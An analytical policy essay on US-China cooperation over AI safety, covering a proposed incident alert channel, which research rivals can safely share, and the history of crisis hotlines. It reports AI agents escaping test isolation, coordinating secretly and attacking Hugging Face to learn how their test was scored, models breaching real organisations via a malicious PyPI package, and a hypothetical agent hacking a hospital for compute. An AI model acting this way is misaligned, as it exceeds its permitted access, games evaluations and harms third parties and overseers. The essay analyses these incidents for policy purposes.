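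The worst case began on 11 July, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could hack. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they found a way to communicate. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted until 13 July. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

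Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an incident channel between the two governments would not have helped before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know enough for Washington to send a warning.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, writes that an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu helped to contain the agents in the incident (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). She presents this as proof that international cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly. It may be weaker evidence than that, since anyone can download an open model without asking anyone in China.

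Other breaches followed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In one case Mythos 5 planted a malicious package in PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* adds that OpenAI's agents had got into several US government websites and the Australian portal, and that similar reports about other laboratories came later.

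The UK AI Security Institute's tests are often mentioned alongside these breaches, but the institute published the results on 28 September, three days after the summit ended. They could have contributed to the agreement only if American officials saw them early, which is possible. The institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated task before the model's release, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its instructions by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

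The breaches cannot explain the dialogue either, because the presidents promised it in May, before they happened. The release of Mythos in April is a more likely cause, as Chow reports that it raised concern in both capitals. The breaches do help explain why the dialogue gained an alarm system. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that the meeting would take place in the shadow of models that had escaped containment and hacked third parties.

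Company heads were also pressing for action. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in July for "urgent action" on the risks of more general AI. OpenAI asked for compulsory national rules on 9 September, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the 12th. Eight days later, Trump's Treasury secretary offered China an alert system. The executives had mostly asked for limits on development, which an alert system doesn't impose. They may have pressed for more modest measures in private, and officials learned much of what they knew from OpenAI's reports on its own agents. But the companies' public appeals seem to have influenced the mood more than the choice of policy.

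The remaining possible explanation is trade. Bessent and He were negotiating a much larger package, and Ng lists what it had produced by November: new boards for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs worth $30 billion, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Negotiators preparing a summit look for items that both presidents can announce and that require little of either side, and an incident channel fits that description. On 8 September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese AI companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Bessent made his offer within a fortnight of that accusation, while the relationship on AI was getting worse, so the offer probably did not depend on AI alone.

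The trade talks probably explain when the channel appeared and why a finance minister announced it. The summer's breaches explain why the AI item was a way to send warnings. That leaves little to attribute to the scientists, although they already had a design. In April 2024 Hass and his co-author asked which channels the governments should use when a fake video from one country spread in the other. Xiao proposed designated emergency contact points on 3 September 2026, 17 days before Bessent spoke.

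According to Bessent, the United States made the proposal, so Xiao's article is very unlikely to have been its source. The article may still have indicated to Washington that Beijing would agree. But officials had other models to draw on. Chhabra had said in 2024 that one purpose of the Geneva talks was "to have a channel open", and Obama and Xi had agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015. The evidence that scientists influenced the governments is weaker here than in either of the other cases.

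The channel also lacks the technical expertise that scientists are best placed to provide. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of mid-November no public statement had explained what would happen after an alert. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the channel. Xiao calls the underlying difficulty an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand frontier models while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. An official who receives an alert will need help from someone who can tell a runaway agent from a human hacker, and on the American side that person probably works for the company responsible.

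### What is narrowing the routes

All of these routes depend on people meeting, and both governments have made that harder.

Since June 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if American officials link them to institutions that support China's military modernisation. Biden kept it in force. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, though Trump soon said Chinese students were welcome. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States as an export to China. The law exempts published research but may cover an unpublished test of an unreleased model.

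The United States and China first signed their agreement on science and technology in 1979 and renewed it, with difficulty, in December 2024. The new version covers only basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies, so the official framework for scientific cooperation does not support work on AI.

Access to the models has become another barrier. In June 2026 a suspension cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models. Washington had eased a ban on Mythos by the time Chow wrote in July, but the episode showed scientists outside the United States how quickly they could lose the ability to check American companies' claims. Beijing is also suspicious of American models. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then forbade its staff to use the model.

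China restricts travel too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal secrets or Washington would detain them. Those who did go were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. Staff at private companies such as DeepSeek know the most about China's best models but are the least likely to attend a Track 2 meeting in Geneva.

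Nature reported in 2022 that the number of researchers who listed both a Chinese and an American affiliation on their papers had fallen by more than 20% in three years. Collaboration on AI has continued, but it isn't keeping pace with the field. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* found that AI papers with authors in both countries had roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but had grown by only 2.1% in the last of those years. At NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, WIRED found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 had authors at institutions in both countries, compared with 141 of 5,290 in 2025, a decline from 3.0% to 2.7%.

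Fear also discourages cooperation that the rules allow, including among scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, who are best placed to explain each country's laboratories to the other. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 of these scientists after a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage led to the prosecution of several academics. Some 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

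Xiao has the same worry from the Chinese side. She writes that experts need to be able to disagree openly without fearing that a technical discussion will make it harder for them to travel later. She does not say which government might punish them, and her point applies equally to both.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how freely Chinese scientists can speak. They can warn about extinction at the Security Council and argue in state media for putting safety before speed. Zeng and Xue Lan joined a public discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 on the existential threat of AI. Xiao even criticizes Beijing, saying it has yet to set out a clear agenda for the official dialogue and has let Washington shape the story. Public criticism goes little further. Chinese experts in these dialogues do not publicly dispute their army's use of AI, and few would want to contradict a position that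 Xi had personally taken.

American scientists also face limits on what they can say, especially inside companies. Until the practice became public in 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise not to disparage it or lose their shares. But an American professor who thinks the president's AI policy is reckless can say so on television. When Chinese and American signatories endorse the same statement, the signatures show what some individuals believe, but the Chinese ones also show what Beijing is willing to tolerate, which may be more useful for an American official to know.

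### Do scientists lead or follow?

The favourable view is that scientists have done what outsiders reasonably can. They worked out a vocabulary, found where the two countries' terms differed, and kept meeting through a pandemic, a trade war and a change of US president. When leaders wanted to say something about AI, the vocabulary and contacts were available. Hass and Edelman take roughly this view of the dialogue, though Edelman doesn't claim that Track 2 has more access than officials do, only that it might contribute better ideas.

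The other view is that leaders consult scientists only once they have decided to act. Kyle Chan told a Brookings event in October 2026 that talks need a "green light from the top in China" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). The experts' agreement of April 2024 had no visible effect until Xi was ready. Bessent, who announced the channel, is a former hedge fund manager and spoke of it as a negotiator would, warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The choice of delegates also supports this view, since the technology policy specialists MacCarthy and Schonander still had to urge both governments to send genuine technical experts along with senior officials (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

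The two views make different predictions about measures that require governments to give something up. If scientists can lead, governments should sometimes adopt such measures because experts have persuaded them they are necessary. The sentence on nuclear weapons ruled out something neither side is known to have planned. Xi's words about control committed him to nothing specific, and the channel does not slow any laboratory down. The two governments have made no progress on the scientists' more demanding proposals, such as a power to halt the training of a dangerous model. On this record, the second view is closer to the truth, at least about governments' decisions.

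The closest thing to an example of scientists moving either government is a set of domestic Chinese rules. Wang Ruomeng announced the rules in November 2026, and they would require developers to disclose safety incidents. Chinese signatories had been requesting this burden on Chinese companies since the Venice meeting, but nobody has yet shown that the drafters got the idea from the signatories.

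## Which kinds of cooperation could rivals accept?

Some of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn higher ratings. Researchers developed the method partly to make models follow human wishes, and it then helped turn text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use. American officials would worry that swapping safety research with Beijing could give away the next such method. Safety work can also expose a country's weak points. To judge whether an AI system could shut down a power grid, researchers have to know how engineers protect the grid, and no government wants its rival to know that.

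### Which research is safe to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to separate the riskier kinds of joint research from the safer ones. They ask whether working together on a subject could:

- push forward the most powerful AI systems in general, including their dangerous abilities;
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead;
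- reveal secrets about something else of strategic value, such as the power grid;
- give a hostile partner an opening, for instance to hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then grade four areas of research on each risk.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
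| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule about when a developer must test a model. They carry the least risk because the people drafting them mostly write down what both sides already know. The remaining risk is that each government will try to shape them to suit its own companies.

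Verification suits rivals because an inspector usually confirms a claim that the other side has already made and need not learn anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might still build a flaw into a jointly designed verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the tool in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws would make that harder.

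Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are riskier because testers have to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so are useful to anyone. Researchers found that adding the instruction "think step by step" greatly improved models' answers on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. Testing whether a model can help design a virus also takes specialist knowledge that governments guard. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre for safety experiments, is riskier still because a partner could use the same machines to build something dangerous.

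These grades are the judgements of 22 researchers, two of whom work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues that produced the red lines. The grades also leave out the benefits of cooperation. An area may look safe because little of importance happens there. For example, a protocol that only records what everybody already does would do no harm but bring no benefit.

Even so, the ranking helps in assessing Bessent's hope that the two sides will exchange test methods. An agreement on who should test a model, how long before release and with how much access would count as a protocol. Handing over the questions testers use to check a model's skill with viruses, and their techniques for drawing that skill out, would count as sharing an evaluation, which carries higher risks. Negotiators could agree on the procedures without sharing the test questions.

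### Locks for a rival's bombs

Governments have faced this choice before with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting warheads with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer with a warhead would threaten Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, and Americans also shared the basic designs with the Soviets.

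The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why Washington did not always do the same. His 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer* compares American decisions about the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China in the 1990s, and Pakistan and Russia in the 2000s. He attributes much of the difference to the technology. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing how their bombs worked. By the 1990s engineers had built the locks deep into the warhead, so explaining them properly meant revealing part of its design. The Clinton administration declined to share the technology when China showed interest.

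After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, including with detectors, fences and training, but did not share the locks used on its own weapons. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States and Russia could go further because scientists from their weapons laboratories had by then worked together for years.

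Some AI safety measures are like the simple locks. Without revealing anything about its own models, an American laboratory could advise a Chinese one to keep an agent off the open internet while testing its hacking ability. A program that monitors a model's internal workings for signs of deception is more like the later locks, since an engineer could hardly explain it without describing the model. A Chinese company would also be reluctant to install such a program if Americans had written it, for the same reason that Pakistan distrusted American locks.

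A better lock adds little to a bomb's power, though it may tempt a government to move its bombs closer to the front. But a reliable method of keeping AI agents obedient would be very useful to any company or army that wanted to use more of them. Rivals may therefore be least willing to share the most valuable safety techniques.

### An agent in a hospital

An incident channel requires less of both sides because a warning need not reveal any techniques. But neither government has said publicly how the channel would work. VOA reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. The two governments would need to settle how to handle such a case from beginning to end.

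Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack, and overnight the agent escapes the test network and breaks into a hospital in Chengdu in search of more computing power. Doctors can't open patient records and have to postpone operations. A Chinese agent could just as well do this to an American hospital. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation.

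Neither government can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of, so the channel has to begin with domestic reporting. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Chinese hospital, as an operator of critical infrastructure, already has to report a serious cyber incident within one hour. The American company's duty is weaker. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not require them to tell the federal government, which would have to make the call to Beijing.

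The hospital may also know about the attack before the company does, as Hugging Face did in July. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. Beijing could then send Washington the addresses of the attacking machines and ask whether an American company has lost track of an agent. Washington could ask a handful of laboratories the same day, and a laboratory that knows what to look for will search its logs much faster.

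### When to call, and what to say

Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a notice is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This threshold is much lower than Chan's and would produce more notices, some of them trivial, but it is more practical. The American company can see that its agent has entered a foreign computer, but not that surgeons in Chengdu have stopped operating, so it wouldn't know it had a duty to warn if that duty began only with serious harm.

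Chan's standard is more useful for deciding how loudly to raise the alarm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds a higher level, saying that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The three suggestions fit together, and the deadlines here are only illustrations:

| What has happened | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
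| An agent has entered a foreign computer without permission | One technical office writes to the other | One day |
| The intrusion is causing serious physical or economic harm | Duty officers speak by phone and alert their ministries | One hour |
| It affects nuclear command or something equally critical | The leaders speak | At once |

The Chinese adviser Gong Ke has called for a shared definition of an AI accident, the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider safe to negotiate. They add that the rules would have to specify what information goes to whom. Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but a hospital dealing with an incident will not know at first which kind it is. Asking for a classification before reporting would only cause delay.

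Competent staff then have to be available to respond at any hour. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need designated contact points, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, are a working model. Their staff are on duty day and night and exchange notices in a fixed format, and in 2013 the two governments agreed to use them for cyber incidents too. An AI version would also need the home phone numbers of engineers at each large laboratory, because a duty officer cannot shut down a company's agent.

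The duty officer needs to tell the hospital when the agent got in, which machines it is using, which passwords it has stolen, whether it is still active and what the company is doing to stop it. The hospital does not need to know how the company trained the model or even which model it was. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

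A warning is harder to share if the agent entered through an unknown flaw in widely used software. The hospital needs to know about the flaw to close it, but American agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret so they can use them, and since 2021 China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. A warning meant for one hospital could give Chinese intelligence a way into thousands of American computers before anyone had repaired them. The sensible course is to tell the software's maker at the same time and give the hospital a temporary defence, such as switching off the affected service. Officials would need to agree on this beforehand, since they won't have time to argue during an attack.

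### Would Beijing believe it was an accident?

A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also say it was an accident. Suppose Beijing at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely. After a real accident, Washington would call nine times out of ten. After an attack that had gone wrong, it might still call eight times out of ten and lie. The call would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 53%.

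Now suppose Washington calls before the hospital has traced the intruder, lists every machine the agent is using and supplies what the hospital needs to remove it. After a real accident, Washington might manage this 60% of the time. A spy agency would do it perhaps 5% of the time, because doing so would wreck its own operation. Beijing's estimate of the chance that this was an accident therefore rises to 92%. An early warning that requires the caller to give something up is much more convincing than any assurance by phone.

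Beijing's initial estimate of the chance of an accident also matters. If it were only 10%, as it might be during a confrontation over Taiwan, the same helpful call would raise it to 57%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why the two sides should use the channel for minor incidents in quiet times. A record of small, honest warnings would give Beijing a reason to start with a higher estimate. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology likewise argue in the title of their article on the September summit that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

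### When nobody picks up

The two countries already have emergency hotlines, but their record is poor. The presidents have had a direct line since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed a targeting error. As Lim and Kok recall, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and it took President Bill Clinton a week to get President Jiang Zemin on the phone to apologise. Many Chinese people still don't believe it was an accident. The bombing is uncomfortably similar to the hospital case, since Americans had harmed Chinese people by mistake and wanted to explain.

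In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew China's military leaders personally, but for hours they did not take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008. It did not help in February 2023, when the Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese ministry said that Washington, by using force, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. It evidently saw talks as conditional on American behaviour.

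Some calls have succeeded. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls. Beijing was frightened and wanted information, whereas in 1999, 2001 and 2023 it was angry, and its officers could not speak until the leadership had settled on a position.

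If an officer can't talk without instructions, a crisis channel should not depend on talking. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had time to read a message, translate it and think. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leaders that the American planes suddenly flying towards Egypt were going to help an American ship that Israel had mistakenly attacked. Operators also sent each other test messages every hour to confirm that the line worked.

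An AI channel could copy this with written notices, a standing order that lets the duty officer acknowledge them, and a daily test message. Beijing could still ignore a notice, but the hospital would already have the list of machines. The two governments could also agree never to suspend the channel in a dispute, but such a promise would be easy to break, and China has broken off military contacts several times.

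### The other options

Besides the channel, officials and researchers have proposed five main kinds of cooperation. They differ in what each side would have to give up, how easily each could check on the other, and how much political trouble they would cause at home.

| Option | Cost | Can the other side check? | Political risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low for procedures, higher for tests of dangerous abilities | Partly, by running the tests on published models | Accusations of helping China measure its progress |
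| Joint research on verification | Low | Yes, if the work is public | Low until somebody proposes inspections |
| Pledges on military use | Low for nuclear launch, possibly high for drones | Hardly | Low, though opponents may call them empty |
| Action against criminals and terrorists | Low | Partly, through test purchases and joint cases | Police requests that target dissidents |
| Limits on development | Very high | Only with inspections that nobody has yet built | Very high |

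Shared test methods would not be equally useful to both countries. Americans can download many Chinese models and check the companies' claims. Chinese testers can't check the best American models this way, because the companies keep the weights secret and don't sell the models in China. Beijing would have to accept more claims without checking them, so it may prefer exchanging procedures to exchanging results.

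By contrast, joint work on verification produces nothing useful for years but commits nobody to anything. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international computing cluster for safety research could also serve as a trial of verification tools. That would let both sides try the tools on machines that hold no secrets, but it would also mean building shared infrastructure, the area with the worst grades. Universities in each country could start more cheaply by testing the same open-source tool on their own machines.

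Crime may be the easiest subject for officials to agree on, because neither government is accused of it. Bucknall and colleagues mention a 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing to cooperate against money laundering through cryptocurrency. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), a Polish report on the Shenzhen meeting, says the presidents discussed telephone and internet fraud as well as human control of AI. Criminals now use AI to imitate voices and write convincing messages, so action against fraud could cover these uses without any new theory of AI risk.

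Biological weapons are a more serious case. A terrorist with advice from an AI model would still need to obtain genetic material, and companies in both countries sell DNA to order. Each government could require its suppliers to screen customers and orders, and each could check the other's suppliers by placing disguised orders. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a similar test, ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The test showed that screening is weak and that outsiders can discover this without inspections.

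The political danger is that the two countries' police disagree about what counts as a crime. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with using fake social media accounts to harass critics of Beijing in the United States. If American AI companies gave China the names of suspicious users on request, some of those users would be dissidents. An agreement would need to cover only a short list of offences, such as fraud and making biological weapons, and allow American officials to refuse requests.

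Pledges on military use are easy to make when they rule out something neither side wants, as in Lima, but neither side can check them. Limits on development are the hardest to accept. The Straits Times reported that Chan considers a grand bargain very unlikely. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump also had less room to deliver on his promises after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Members of Congress compete to be tough on China, and they would probably tolerate a duty officer in an alert centre but not a treaty that capped American models.

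### Are small steps only theatre?

People who fear that AI could soon escape human control may think these measures don't address the main danger. In their view, a hotline lets two presidents look responsible while laboratories keep building more dangerous systems, and the governments set no limits during the years they spend on contact points. The history of nuclear testing gives this objection some support. The 1963 treaty moved tests underground, where they no longer spread fallout, and the public lost much of its interest in the issue. A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate, and the US Senate then refused to ratify it.

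Small steps can postpone limits only if somebody is about to adopt them, and nobody in power in Washington or Beijing is proposing any. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that in the short term "the low-hanging fruit is this risk conversation", about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do at home to reduce them. Some small steps also make larger ones easier. A channel for the two governments to share reports of AI incidents needs laws that make companies report accidents, and a future limit would need the same laws. The channel would also give both governments a shared list of things that had gone wrong, which would be more useful when they argue about limits than two rival lists.

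That reply holds only if the channel actually operates. If it does, both governments should be able, within a year or so, to name the office that answers, publish a definition of an incident and hold a joint exercise. EconoTimes reported in mid-November that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel. If that is still true at the end of 2027, the critics will have been right about this step.

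### Do talks reward Beijing?

Critics on the opposite side of American politics object that treating China as a partner in AI safety would make a government that censors its citizens and, on the American account, steals from American companies look like a responsible guardian of the technology. Beijing does want this recognition, so the objection can't be dismissed. Talks on AI are also tied to other disputes. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting reported by RMF24, Trump told Xi that Washington "does not support" independence for Taiwan. That is a familiar American formula, but Beijing publicised it alongside the friendly remarks about AI.

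Most of the prestige comes from summits rather than technical offices. Xi can show other countries a photograph of the two presidents announcing a dialogue on "super intelligence", but he gains no prestige from a duty officer's message about a hospital's server. Washington could limit that prestige by letting specialists run the channel out of public view, though the channel needed the presidents' approval to begin and may need it again whenever relations worsen.

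Deeply hostile governments can also keep warning each other. In 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its last nuclear treaty with the United States but kept notifying Washington of long-range missile launches. In November 2024, it warned Washington through the nuclear risk reduction channel shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials received that warning without being seen as endorsing the attack.
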